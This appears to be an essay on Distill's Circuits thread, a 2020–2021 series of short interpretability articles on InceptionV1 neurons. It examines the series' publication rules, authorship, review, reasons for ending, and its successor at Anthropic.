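# Distill's Circuits thread as a format for publishing collaborative research

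## What the Circuits thread was and why it used short articles

The Circuits thread was a series of nine linked short articles on the inner workings of one neural network. Distill, an online machine learning journal run by volunteers, published it in 2020 and 2021 and called this kind of collection a "thread". Chris Olah and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI organised the series to learn whether people could understand an image-recognition network neuron by neuron. They also wanted to try out a way of publishing in which researchers release small, early findings, discuss them in an open chat channel and print outside experts' criticism beside them. The research belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out which algorithms a network has learned by studying its internal parts.

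### The journal behind the thread

Shan Carter and Olah, then both at Google Brain, launched Distill in March 2017 after running it informally for some months. Researchers had begun to explain machine learning with interactive diagrams, and Carter and Olah complained in their launch announcement, *Distill* (2017), that no research venue was dedicated to such work. Traditional venues could not publish interactive figures, so many of these explanations earned their authors no academic credit. The founders therefore gave Distill the standard features of a journal, including a serial number and a place in Google Scholar. Nielsen, a member of the journal's steering committee, described the ideal article in a post also titled *Distill* (2017) as one in which readers change a model and immediately see the result.

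Olah (2017) gave another reason to publish in a journal, which is relevant to any collaborative series. A personal blog gives most of the credit to its owner, and a company's blog excludes outside collaborators, while a journal lists every author's name and affiliation at the top of the page.

Distill had published only 12 papers by August 2018. In an editorial that month (Distill, 2018), the editors hoped for more short articles on narrow topics. They also worried that their high expectations led authors to hold back results until the work was mature, which might be bad for the field. They did not change their policy on early results at the time, but asked readers for ideas. The Circuits thread, which opened in March 2020, published short articles on narrow topics and let authors share results earlier.

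### Features, circuits and a car detector

The Circuits thread was about InceptionV1, an image-recognition model with about 10,000 distinct neurons. On the thread's page, Distill described that as a large number, but one a group could still tackle.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that opened the thread, introduced its vocabulary. A feature is a property of the input, such as a curve or a floppy ear, that a neuron or a combination of neurons responds to. A circuit is a set of features and the weighted connections between them. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of neurons in the previous layer by its weights, adds up the results, and passes the sum on if it is positive. An earlier neuron therefore excites a later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative.

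One neuron in the middle-to-late layers of InceptionV1 detects cars. It uses window features in the upper part of the image patch it covers and wheel features in the lower part, and a researcher can see this arrangement in the weights.

The organisers of the Circuits thread thought the natural unit of publication was a short paper on one circuit or one small family of features. Their main reason was that a finding of this size is complete in itself and takes a few pages to explain.

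The same example also shows a weakness in the plan to proceed neuron by neuron, which needs most neurons to be sensible units of study. In the next layer, InceptionV1 spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly respond to dogs, and has no pure car detector. Olah and colleagues called this "superposition", and called neurons that respond to unrelated things "polysemantic". If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. Interpretability researchers working on language models later turned to tools such as sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into more interpretable units than its neurons were thought to be. Whether neurons are sensible units is an open question again, because Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that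 neurons give as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do.

### Why an ordinary paper did not fit

The thread's organisers conceded that a single circuit was a small and unusual topic for a machine-learning paper. The *Call For Papers* (2020) for NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, limited submissions to eight pages of content, and reviewers judged them on technical quality, novelty, potential impact and clarity. Eight pages is ample for one circuit, but novelty and impact are harder to show for one family of curve detectors among 10,000 neurons. The call also warned against "slicing contributions too thinly", which was a risk for a planned series of such papers. If two submissions by the same authors were so close that publishing one would make the other too incremental to accept, the conference could treat them as duplicates and reject everything those authors had submitted.

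The other difficulty was time. The NeurIPS (2020) calendar set the paper deadline for 5 June 2020 and the decision for 26 September, 16 weeks later. The wait has since grown to 20 weeks, from 6 May to 24 September, in NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* (2026). Authors could release results quickly by posting a preprint, but criticism still came slowly. The thread's organisers wanted faster and more continuous publication, with review and discussion alongside it.

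A full Distill article was no quicker to produce. Distill told authors in its instructions that writing and illustrating one often took 100 hours or more. The editors considered only complete submissions. They took roughly one to four weeks to decide whether an article was worth reviewing, and peer review then took about one to three months. The obstacle was the polish required, not length, since Distill already said on its reviewer form that it welcomed short articles with a narrow but valuable scope.

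Lowering the bar for publication fit poorly with the journal's founding idea. Olah had started Distill to reduce what he called research debt, the confusion that builds up when people rush out discoveries without explaining them well. Greydanus (2020) admired the journal for this reason in *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning*, written just after he had published a full article there. He thought many papers in the field were poorly written, soon outdated or wrong. A thread of early findings could easily have added to the research debt, and the organisers relied on labelling, open discussion and outside comment to prevent that.

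### The announced rules

Participation began in the #circuits channel on Distill's Slack, a workplace messaging service. Anyone could join, and a newcomer without a project could ask there for a small one. Conferences and the journal proper dealt with authors who already had a paper, and had no equivalent to the channel.

A contributor then proposed an article in the channel, and contributors who had already written for the thread decided whether to include it. If they disagreed, an uninvolved editor decided. NeurIPS reviewers could not see who had written a paper. An editor decided whether to publish a full Distill article, usually with advice from outside reviewers. An editor who was also an author had to hand the article to an independent "acting editor".

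The thread's rule let previous authors decide whether to add an article. They knew the subject best, but they also had the most reason to want the series to succeed. In March 2020, the only previous authors were *Zoom In*'s six, all of them at OpenAI, and two of them had founded the journal. An uninvolved editor came in only after a disagreement, so under the rule as announced, a group of like-minded authors could add an article without any outsider's consent. Someone copying the format might want to involve an outside editor every time.

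Readers were meant to treat everything in the thread as early-stage, exploratory research. Full Distill articles faced a stricter standard. Reviewers scored from one to five how well the evidence supported the claims, how frankly the authors examined their limitations, and how easily others could replicate or falsify the results. Full articles could also include conjecture if the authors marked it as such. NeurIPS could reject a paper for insufficient experiments. The thread was also a "living document" to which the organisers would keep adding articles, whereas NeurIPS allowed only minor corrections once a paper was final.

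Instead of a reviewer's verdict, the organisers promised critical commentary from experts in adjacent fields, published between the articles. They had reason to think this would work, because in 2019 Olah and Ludwig Schubert, who later co-wrote *Zoom In*, had organised *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), which collected six signed comments on a much-debated paper along with replies from its authors. Some of the commentators were already working on the paper's results, and the organisers approached others for their expertise. Several ran new experiments, and some spent weeks on replication. Two who began as sceptics independently reproduced the central experiment. NeurIPS also published the reviews of papers it accepted, but the reviewers stayed anonymous and authors had one week and one page to reply.

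The precedent was favourable, though, because the 2019 paper had set off arguments on social media and in reading groups before Distill invited comments. Outside experts have much less reason to spend weeks on an article about a single family of neurons.

The last rule, on credit, was that a citation of the whole thread lists every participant alphabetically and can add new names as the thread grows, while each article keeps its own citation and authors. NeurIPS, by contrast, allowed no changes to the author list after the paper deadline. The thread's published citation doesn't quite follow the alphabetical rule. Seven names run in order from Cammarata to Voss, followed by Egan and Lim, who were probably added later.

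### The scientific case for small claims

Olah and colleagues tied the format to an argument about evidence. Interpretability researchers had no agreed way to judge one another's work. Some wanted a benchmark to score each method, and others wanted studies of whether a method helped its users. *Zoom In* proposed the standard of natural science, under which a researcher makes a claim about a particular network and others try to disprove it.

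A whole network is so complicated that claims about it are hard to test in this way, but anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights. If the account of the car detector above is right, for instance, cutting its connections to the wheel features should weaken its response to cars.

The team had run such tests. In the conference talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) reported that removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks caused the network to misclassify animals that faced right. In a more demanding test, the researchers wrote a small program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers by hand, following their own account of how the network detects curves. The artificial detectors behaved much like the learned ones. Both tests could have failed, and each is small enough to report in a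 short article.

The authors acknowledged that a statement about a circuit covers far less than a statement about how a model behaves. They could only say that, with enough effort, it seemed possible to break the larger kind down into the smaller. Much of that work remained. In the same talk, Olah said the team understood about 3,000 of the 10,000 neurons quite well. A commenter under *Zoom In*, a forum post about the essay, worried that researchers might learn to tell good stories about 95% of a network's weights while missing something important in the other 5%. Another commenter suggested rebuilding the network from the understood part alone and measuring how much performance it lost. That would be a good test of the collection as a whole, but no single short article could provide it, and under the thread's rules nobody was responsible for it.

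Olah and colleagues had also noticed a worry among interpretability researchers that the work was too qualitative to count as science. They answered it with the history of the microscope. By their account, the instrument languished for around fifty years until Robert Hooke published drawings of what he had seen through it, including the first picture of a cell. The discovery of cells was a qualitative result, and a new branch of biology grew out of it.

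This is only a partial defence of the format. It shows that a field can begin with careful pictures and descriptions, so a journal should not reject them on principle. It cannot show that InceptionV1's neurons are like cells in the relevant sense, and researchers had published doubts about whether seemingly meaningful neurons were what they appeared to be. The editing tests answer those doubts better. The authors also acknowledged that they could be wrong. They modelled their three main claims on three that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the last of which was badly wrong. Their own third claim was that similar features and circuits form in different networks, and they said they had only anecdotal evidence for it.

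Distill's editors called threads an experiment. They thought it possible that threads were a great format "and also possible they're terrible", and planned to try two before reconsidering. The second, Distill's *Thread* (2020) on self-organising systems, opened in August 2020 with the same rules and its own channel. The editors did not say in either announcement what would count as success or when they would decide. Ten months later Distill (2021) suspended the journal but left both threads free to continue.

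## How the articles were divided, written and opened to contributors

Distill published the thread's nine articles over thirteen months, five of them within about ten weeks in early 2021.

| Date | Subject | First author |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March 2020 | Why neurons and circuits deserve study | Chris Olah |
| 2020 | The 1,056 neurons in InceptionV1's first five layers | Chris Olah |
| 2020 | Curve detectors: what they respond to | Nick Cammarata |
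| 8 December 2020 | Rotated, resized and recoloured copies of one feature | Chris Olah |
| 27 January 2021 | High-low frequency detectors | Ludwig Schubert |
| 30 January 2021 | Curve detectors: how the network builds them | Nick Cammarata |
| 4 February 2021 | Methods for picturing weights | Chelsea Voss |
| 5 April 2021 | Similar neurons that gather in one branch of a layer | Chelsea Voss |
| 8 April 2021 | Striped weights near the end of a network | Michael Petrov |

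Only three of the nine articles had the scope the organisers had planned, which was a single circuit or small family of features. Two of these were on curves and one was on high-low frequency detectors. The other six were an essay, a survey, a guide to methods and three articles on patterns found across whole layers.

In *Weight Banding*, Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021) gave a reason for the change, calling the small scale of circuits one of the approach's major limitations. They studied horizontal stripes in the weights of a network's last convolutional layer. When they trained a simplified network on images turned by 90 degrees, the stripes became vertical. When they removed the step that averages the layer's output over all positions in the image, the stripes disappeared. Both results held in two of the three standard networks they then trained from scratch, but in the third, VGG19,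 the stripes remained after this step was removed. Describing InceptionV1 one neuron at a time would not have revealed these effects.

### One family of neurons in one article

A high-low frequency detector responds where fine detail on one side meets a smooth area on the other, as where the feathers on a hummingbird's head meet a blurred background. In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) described fifteen such neurons in one early layer of InceptionV1. They chose this family partly because nobody had expected it, which made it a counterexample to the possible objection that circuits research only works on features people already have in mind.

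The authors used three methods to test what the neurons detect. The first was feature visualisation, in which a program starts from random noise and alters the image until a neuron responds as strongly as possible. The resulting images always contained the contrast between fine and coarse patterns, even when the authors pushed the program to produce varied images. Next, they collected the training photographs that activated the neurons most. Some showed a change of texture without an object's edge, such as the text of a watermark, so the neurons were not simply boundary detectors. Finally, the authors drew artificial patterns and rotated them. Each neuron responded most strongly to a limited range of orientations, and together the family covered all 360 degrees.

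"High-Low Frequency Detectors" examines the weights from earlier layers to explain how the network builds these detectors. Non-negative matrix factorisation, a mathematical technique, reduces these weights to two groups of neurons, one that responds to fine patterns in general and one that responds to coarse patterns. Every detector combines the same two groups. Each group inhibits the detector in the positions where the other excites it, and the direction of this arrangement sets the detector's orientation.

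The network mainly uses the detectors to find the edges of objects. Eight of the 20 neurons in the next layer with the strongest connections to the family help detect boundaries, mostly regardless of which side has the fine detail. Similar detectors also appear in three other networks, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the layers.

The three tests make up for one another's weaknesses fairly well. An artificial image shows what causes a response but may not resemble the images the network normally processes, while a photograph is realistic but contains many things at once. The check in other networks is less thorough. The article showed matching neurons and found the same two ingredients in their weights, but did not measure how close the matches were.

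Eight days later, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, used the same neurons to warn about the common shortcut of multiplying the weights of successive layers to see how an early neuron affects a much later one. A boundary detector accepts fine detail on either side, so the positive and negative effects cancel, and the multiplied weights suggest no influence where there are two strong ones. *Visualizing Weights* could make this point briefly because the earlier article had already explained the neurons, which is an advantage of publishing linked articles.

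Publication was slow, however. *Zoom In* summarized the detectors and credited Schubert with a detailed analysis, but readers had to wait ten months for the article on them, which had most of the evidence.

### One investigation in two articles

The team had more trouble with the ten curve detectors in another early layer. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) wanted to persuade sceptics that at least these neurons detect what they appear to detect. They distinguished four claims: that curves themselves cause the response, that the neurons respond to curves of many sizes, colours and textures, that they have no important second function, and that together they cover all orientations.

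For one of the neurons, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly it had responded to each. The labels separated cleanly by strength of response, with curves drawing the strongest. But strong responses were rare, and the authors estimated that across the whole dataset, most images labelled as curves drew a weak response or none. They blamed this partly on labelling errors, since Cammarata had looked at so many curves that he began to see afterimages. When they weighted each response by its size, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. They considered this consistent with a curve detector and attributed the other 45% to missed curves and misfires, though a sceptic could reasonably ask for more evidence about that share.

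The authors also tested the neurons on drawings, some of which produced responses 24 standard deviations above average. Barely visible changes to a drawing could shift the response by several standard deviations, and the authors reported this as a sign that the detectors are fragile.

A separate article, *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021), explained how the network builds the detectors. It traced the neurons back to earlier line and edge detectors and presented the handwritten replacement that Olah had shown in his conference talk.

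The team began with a single paper but later decided to split it into three, on the neurons' behaviour, their circuits and a comparison between models. At the start they expected to understand the family of neurons in a week, and they worried that ten neurons were too narrow a topic for a paper. They spent months on it and concluded that a complete investigation would take a book. An organiser who plans one article per family can therefore expect some families to need more than one.

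The split also made it hard to assign credit. Olah had noticed in mid-2018 that the curve neurons formed a family, and Cammarata developed the early experiments, long before either knew that there would be separate articles. *Curve Detectors* notes that ideas usually take shape before researchers decide where one publication ends and the next begins, and that threads make this problem worse. The authors tried to isolate the contributions to each article, and *Curve Circuits* says again that this was difficult. A shared record of who did what, kept from the beginning and cited by every article, would have avoided some of the trouble.

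### Who wrote the articles

Seven of the nine people in the thread's citation were at OpenAI when they first appeared as authors. Cammarata, Goh, Olah and Schubert are authors on all nine articles, according to *Olah, Chris*, ML Anthology's list of Olah's publications.

The order of names doesn't reliably show who did the work. Voss is the first author of *Visualizing Weights*, but the contribution statement credits Olah with writing the article and designing its original figures. Voss moved it into Distill's format, improved the diagrams and edited some of the text. Voss also wrote the article on branches, starting from an earlier version by Olah, who had first observed the phenomenon. Readers know this only because the articles have statements that credit research, writing and other work separately. Turning a colleague's notes into a publication is much of the work in a series like this,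 and the arrangement seems fair to the person who does it, but it depends on readers checking the contribution statements as well as the byline.

The two authors from outside OpenAI, Ben Egan and Swee Kiat Lim, joined by contributing code. *Visualizing Weights* came with notebooks, documents in which readers can run the methods. Olah wrote one for TensorFlow, and Egan and Lim wrote one for PyTorch, the other main machine-learning toolkit. The job suited newcomers because it had a clear end and didn't require them to have taken part in the earlier research. Egan later commented on drafts of the last two articles.

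### How many people took part

In his June 2020 talk, Olah said the Slack channel had more than 300 members and about 20 active participants. He said about ten researchers from several institutions were working on circuits projects, and that there were several unpublished drafts. He did not say whether the ten included his own team, or who had written the drafts.

*Curve Circuits* notes in its acknowledgements that the channel had more than 600 members by the end of January 2021. It gives no new count of active participants, so the growth shows wider interest but not necessarily more research.

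Most of the outsiders the authors thanked had commented on drafts. Vincent Tjeng did so for seven of the nine articles but was not an author of any. For *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), Tjeng and Daniel Filan pointed out poorly explained passages, and Smitty van Bodegom tracked down a browser bug.

Some outsiders influenced the research itself. In 2019, Brian Wandell urged the team to use tuning curves, which plot a neuron's response as one property of the image changes, and to pay attention to families of neurons. Both investigations described above rely on this advice. Brice Ménard encouraged the team to study the statistics of neurons' responses and later to look for larger structures. But Wandell gave his advice before the thread opened, and Olah listed Ménard in his talk among the team's friends at other organisations, so existing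 contacts may have mattered more to the science than the open channel did.

The channel did bring in some ideas. Patrick Mineault, a participant, suggested a parallel between the article on branches and a region of the primate visual cortex. Matthew Nolan, another participant, co-wrote the thread's one signed expert comment.

### Promised articles, expert comments and review

The third curve article, on how the neurons compare between models, is not among the nine, and ML Anthology's list of Olah's publications has no such title either.

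An article on dog heads also failed to appear. *Zoom In* described how InceptionV1 recognises left-facing and right-facing dog heads along separate pathways, which inhibit each other before later neurons combine them. Olah and colleagues planned to return to this circuit in depth and test their account by editing the weights. Olah's talk had included the result of one such edit. The article on equivariance, its term for the pattern of transformed copies, shows only the circuit's final step, where the pathways join.

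In *Zoom In*, the organisers also looked forward to future articles by Stefan Sietzen, who had taken many of their ideas further. He is not an author of any article in the thread, though five of them acknowledge his feedback.

The promised expert commentary apparently appeared only once. Voss, Goh and colleagues (2021) reported in *Branch Specialization* that when a layer is divided into branches, neurons with related functions gather in the same branch. In one layer of InceptionV1, all 30 curve-related features were in a branch with 96 of the layer's 480 neurons. They put the odds of this happening by chance at less than one in 10<sup>20</sup>.

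Nolan, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, and Ian Hawes, a doctoral student there, responded as neuroscientists. They wrote that many in their field would expect each area of the neocortex to need its own developmental mechanism, whereas the branches specialised without special instructions. They proposed disabling units in artificial networks to imitate the loss of particular neurons in Alzheimer's disease. Their comment gives readers a perspective that the article's authors said they lacked, but it doesn't challenge the article's evidence or include a replication, as Distill's 2019 discussion had. The authors had noted that the specialised branches also used larger filters than their neighbours, which might explain part of the effect. Nolan and Hawes did not discuss this.

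No article names a reviewer or includes a reviewer's report. The only visible signs of review are acknowledgements to people who commented on drafts and an invitation to report errors on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Some of the comments may have been demanding, but the authors didn't publish them, so readers cannot tell which claims outsiders questioned or what the authors changed in response. Publishing a few of the sharper exchanges with these commenters, who had already read the drafts, would have come closer to the critical commentary the organisers had promised.

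### The same format in another thread

The articles in Distill's thread on self-organising systems were about neural cellular automata, grids of cells that all follow one learned rule and respond only to their neighbours. In *Growing Neural Cellular Automata*, Mordvintsev, Randazzo and colleagues (2020) trained such cells to grow a picture from a single cell and repair it after damage. A reading list on Ecosyste.ms dates that article to February 2020, six months before the thread opened, so the organisers started with an article Distill had already published.

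The next article, *Self-classifying MNIST Digits* (2020), adapted the model so that cells arranged as a handwritten digit had to agree on which digit they formed. In the first version, all the cells agreed on only 66% of digits after 200 steps. The article traced the problem to signals that kept growing. Changing the training objective and adding noise raised the figure to 88%. The article included the failed attempt, which is the kind of unfinished detail that threads were meant to allow.

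Two more articles followed in 2021. In February, *Self-Organising Textures* (Niklasson, Mordvintsev and colleagues) applied the cells to visual textures. In May, *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Cellular Automata* (Ettore Randazzo and colleagues) described how to make trained cells behave differently.

That thread has four articles and five names in its citation, while the Circuits thread has nine of each. The same four people wrote the first three articles, and Sam Greydanus, who had already published in Distill, joined them for the one on digits. The group spanned institutions, since Randazzo worked at Google Research and Michael Levin at the Allen Discovery Center, but they were working together before the thread began.

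New collaborators later followed up the May 2021 article outside the thread, in *Adversarial Takeover of Neural Cellular Automata*. The two lead authors, Cavuoti and Sacco, came from the universities of Trieste and Pisa, and wrote it with Randazzo and Levin. Threads were supposed to attract this kind of contribution, but Distill suspended publication soon after the May article, so the paper's absence from the thread is weak evidence about the format.

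### Why so few outsiders became authors

Lack of interest can't be the main reason, because hundreds of people joined the Circuits channel and some were working on projects within three months of the thread opening.

The contribution statements better support another explanation, that the OpenAI team had a long head start. The team had been collecting findings since 2018, and much of the thread was a write-up of them. A newcomer had to start a new investigation, and even the experienced team had spent months on ten neurons after expecting to need a week. Thirteen months was not much time for a part-time volunteer to learn the methods, finish a study and write it up. The other thread also fits this explanation, since its authors started with a working model and a published article.

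Better tools may have helped the insiders as well. Voss and colleagues wrote that they discovered branch specialisation only because an early version of Schubert's software made it easy to browse a layer's neurons. But OpenAI released a public version of that software, and open-source libraries covered the basic techniques, so outsiders were not excluded.

Other explanations are guesses. Previous authors decided which articles to include and might have discouraged proposals, but there is no public record of a proposal they refused. Outsiders may have seen little career value in a short exploratory article, or preferred to publish under their own names elsewhere. The organisers may have had too little time to mentor people. Olah's unpublished drafts would be the best evidence, if anyone could find out who wrote them and why they stopped. The organiser of a new series could easily settle such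 questions by keeping a public list of proposed articles, with a note on what happened to each.

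## Why Distill stopped and what it cost to run

On 2 July 2021 Distill's editors announced that the journal would take a one-year break, which they might extend indefinitely. They would finish the papers already under review, let both threads keep adding articles, and perhaps publish some commentary. Of the four people who drafted the announcement, Olah and Cammarata had written for the Circuits thread and Greydanus for the thread on self-organising systems.

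Distill no longer accepts submissions. Its home page now describes it as a journal that "operated 2016-2021" and is on indefinite hiatus.

In explaining why Distill stopped, its editors described exhaustion and a growing doubt in 2021 that their work needed a journal. They did not blame a lack of readers. By August 2018, Distill had reached more than a million people and 2.9 million page views, and its papers had averaged 23 citations each. That average would have put it in the top 2% of journals in a standard index, although the editors admitted that a journal with 12 papers can more easily publish only influential ones.

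### Unpaid editing

Few machine-learning researchers can also design an interactive article, so the editors helped authors with diagrams, writing and structure. In 2018 they said this could take 20 to 80 hours per article, and in 2021 they recalled spending more than 50 hours on some early articles. The editors were volunteers with full research jobs, and they compared the effort to writing a short article of their own.

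Much of the editors' help came too late, because authors had already settled an article's basic design by the time they submitted it. The editors also could not choose how many people they mentored or whether those people shared their interests. The Circuits channel suited mentoring better because newcomers could ask for advice before they had written anything.

A Distill editor who had spent weeks helping an author then had to accept or reject the article. In 2018 the editors called this dual role "paralyzing" and said it had made some reviews slow and indecisive. They dropped mentoring from their review policy, began to judge submissions as they stood, and planned to recruit more editors. Three years later each article still took a lot of work, reviews had become slower, and several volunteers had burned out.

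The change of policy probably failed because the editors kept their standards. They wrote in 2021 that they had never set clear limits on what they owed authors and constantly felt they were falling short. The journal's prize for explanatory work suffered from the same perfectionism. It drew 59 entries, some of them lecture series many hours long, and by August 2018 the editors had still not chosen a winner. A similar venue should cap the hours an editor spends on each article and accept that some articles will be less polished. It would also help to have one person advise the author and another make the decision.

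The editors considered handing Distill to someone else, but they felt protective of its unusual character and preferred to leave it as it was. They also worried that a half-hearted Distill would discourage other people from starting something better.

### Editors who were also authors

Outsiders criticised Distill mainly for its lack of independence. In *Has Google Become a Journal Publisher*, the publishing executive Kent Anderson (2018) counted 26 authors on its first ten publications, including 21 Google employees and 12 editors. He reached 12 by counting bylines, six for Olah, five for Carter and one for Arvind Satyanarayan, who became an editor two months after his article appeared. Counting by article supports Anderson's point better, because Olah or Carter co-wrote seven of the ten, according to Distill's list of publications.

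Carter and Olah called Distill "an independent organization" when they launched it. Anderson doubted this because he could find no record of a separate legal entity and Google owned the web domain. He had emailed the editors and an adviser, but none of them answered. He advised the journal to separate from Google and appoint an editorial board. In a reply to a reader, he added that if Distill was a house journal, it should be labelled as one, like IBM's.

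The blogger Stephen Downes defended Distill. He thought people already took it seriously, and that scholarly publications were the ones that needed to adapt. This is a fair reply to Anderson's advice about management, but it doesn't address his complaint that editors were publishing in their own journal.

The editors came closer to an answer two months after Anderson's article, though they did not mention him. They wrote that conflicts of interest were common in such a small community and that steering committee members had been finding independent editors for the affected articles. Under the new rules, the journal would choose the acting editor itself and name the editor publicly if it published the article.

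Olah and Carter's share of the journal then fell. Excluding editorials, one or both of them co-wrote six of the next 20 entries on Distill's list, which counts each thread as a single entry. Counting each thread article separately raises the figure to 14 of 31.

By 2021 the editors had held back several of their own articles to avoid criticism, although they thought readers would have valued them. They argued that because few people had both the skills and the enthusiasm for this kind of writing, many of those who did ended up running the journal. They concluded that there was something wrong with a journal's structure if it made useful articles look corrupt.

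The Circuits thread was more open to this criticism than an ordinary Distill article, because its existing authors, including both founding editors, could add articles without an acting editor. Articles added this way lacked the independent decision to publish that regular articles had, though this doesn't show that they were weak. Anderson was also writing almost two years before the thread opened. An organiser who doesn't want an outside editor for every article could use a house label, as Anderson suggested, which gives up the claim to independence without misleading readers.

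### The theory the editors abandoned

Distill's founders had expected universities to give researchers credit for unusual online work, such as interactive explanations, if a journal published it. They expected this credit to lead more researchers to produce such work.

The editors no longer believed either part of this. They thought liberal institutions rewarded good work wherever it appeared, while conservative ones were not swayed by Distill's status as a journal. Olah said in *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview released in August 2021, that only a small group of institutions fell in between, and that a journal might change the outcome at those.

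The editors also decided that they had been wrong about what held authors back, and that the main obstacles were the effort an article took and the rare combination of scientific and design skill it required. Olah gave the example of a tutorial that earns the same credit as an ordinary paper but takes five times the effort. He thought few people would write one for career reasons, and that those who did write one were mostly driven by enthusiasm. Greydanus described one source of the extra work. When he wrote a conference paper he imagined explaining his results to a professor, but for Distill he imagined a smart undergraduate.

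The editors based these conclusions on their own experience and cited no survey of authors or hiring committees. The journal's small output fits their view, because a million readers and a formal venue had brought in few submissions they could publish. But this is weak evidence, because Distill told authors in its guidelines that it had to reject many articles, including good ones. A less demanding venue might have attracted more work.

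Olah's own career gives some support to their doubts about the value of a journal. His most widely read piece was a tutorial on a type of neural network. He published it on his personal blog, and people had read it several million times. A well-known writer evidently doesn't need a journal to find an audience, but an unknown one might, and a large audience is not the same as academic credit.

### The case for self-publication

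In their 2021 announcement, the editors recommended that most authors publish their own work, either on a website built for a single article or on a future preprint server for interactive articles. David Ha and his collaborators had already built such a website for their article on world models, using Distill's free template. A separate website also avoided Olah's old objection to blogs, that they give their owners too much of the credit.

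Self-publishing authors can release work quickly, on any topic and in any format. They can still ask colleagues for comments first, and the editors thought this informal review was often faster and more constructive than a journal's. The authors want it done quickly, and the reviewers are trying to help someone they know rather than deciding whether to accept a paper.

The editors also listed the benefits of journal review. It can catch errors and misinformation, save readers from papers that aren't worth their time, and give feedback to junior researchers who can't get it elsewhere. It can push research groups to engage with one another's criticism. Hiding the names of authors and reviewers may also make decisions fairer.

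They suspected that journals were an inefficient way to get these benefits. They argued that for every paper whose errors could harm the public, thousands are read only by a few specialists, the same people asked to review them. They were also unsure how many errors reviewers catch. They preferred to concentrate review on important or controversial papers, and pointed to their discussion articles, for which reviewers had been willing to spend "orders of magnitude more energy" than usual.

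This is a good argument for not reviewing every paper in the same way, but it is less convincing for junior researchers. Informal review works best for authors who already know experts, and the editors had just said that journals help people who don't. They said they wanted to find better ways to support such people but did not propose any. They also did not explain how readers would sort through a growing number of unreviewed papers.

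The Circuits thread's single signed comment suggests that concentrating on controversial papers would do little for a series of small articles. Self-publication can also hide criticism. Distill published the reviews of the regular articles it accepted, but comments between colleagues usually stay private unless authors ask for permission to print them, and most comments on the Circuits drafts were never published.

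### Why no more Circuits articles followed

The Circuits thread's last two articles came out on 5 and 8 April 2021, twelve weeks before the editors announced Distill's break. The second, *Weight Banding*, did not announce an end to the series, and it mentioned follow-up experiments that had been discussed but not run.

Two articles on neural networks for graphs appeared after Distill announced its break, and the editors had explicitly allowed the threads to continue. The last issue listed in Distill's *Information for Archivists & Librarians* is from September 2021.

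A more important change had come on 29 December 2020, when OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving to start a new project with "a handful" of colleagues. OpenAI did not name them, but a commenter in a forum discussion at the time, *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, reported that Olah had announced on Twitter that he was leaving too. This agrees with the introduction to another August 2021 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, which says that Olah led OpenAI's interpretability team until December 2020 and then helped start Anthropic. Anthropic announced $124 million in funding on 28 May 2021, a date recorded in Matuschak's *Anthropic AI*.

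Commenters in the forum discussion named several other people who had left OpenAI, but no other Circuits author. Carter was writing with Anthropic's interpretability team by April 2024, according to a byline in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), but may have joined much earlier.

The thread continued for a while after Olah, the team's leader, left, with a burst of five articles in early 2021. The team may have been clearing its backlog of drafts, although the dates alone can't show that.

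The authors also had other work. In March 2021, between the third and fourth of those five articles, the thread's seven OpenAI authors and Alec Radford published a long Distill article on CLIP, a newer model that matches images with captions.

 

By then Olah was becoming more interested in much larger systems. He told 80,000 Hours that the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. His team at Anthropic went on to study language models and published the results on its own website as the *Transformer Circuits Thread*. The team writes there that the original series ran from March 2020 to April 2021, and that they would previously have submitted their new work to Distill. The journal's closure therefore affected where the next series appeared, but it did not end the first one, which had already stopped.

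Olah seems to have still believed in the format. In the 80,000 Hours interview about his career, he said Distill's collections of incremental articles seemed to have been "quite successful". The change of employer, the new subject, a shortage of finished drafts and the burnout at the journal could each have contributed to the thread's end. The announcements and interviews from 2021 do not show which mattered most.

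## How interpretability researchers have published since

Olah's team at Anthropic opened the Transformer Circuits Thread in December 2021, five months after Distill suspended publication. The thread studies transformers, the type of network behind language models. On the site's home page, Anthropic says the Distill thread inspired its attempt to turn these models back into programs that people can understand. With Distill closed, the team followed David Ha's example and built its own website, which had grown to 35 items by April 2025.

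### What the team publishes on its site

The team publishes its main results in long papers. The first explained how very small transformers compute their answers. In March 2025 the team published two together, one on a method for tracing a model's steps on a single prompt and one on what the team found by applying the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

Shorter notes are for opinions and early results. *Interpretability Dreams*, from May 2023, discusses the field's long-term aims, and several notes from late 2024 and early 2025 cover ways to compare two models. At the launch, the team also posted exercises it had written to improve its own understanding, a code library for making interactive diagrams, and a description of its in-house software for studying large models.

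The team also recorded a few videos in 2021 to share rough ideas with colleagues at other institutions. It asked viewers on the page *Transformer Circuit Videos* to treat the videos like talks on early results at a research group's meeting, and noted that its first paper had already superseded some of them. It later made a very similar request about the Circuits Updates, a series of written notes.

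### Circuits Updates

The first of these, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), contains eight short research notes, each signed by one to seven people. The team asked readers to treat the results like those a colleague might share for a few minutes at a lab meeting. It expected to publish more on some of them within months, while others were minor points that would probably never become a paper.

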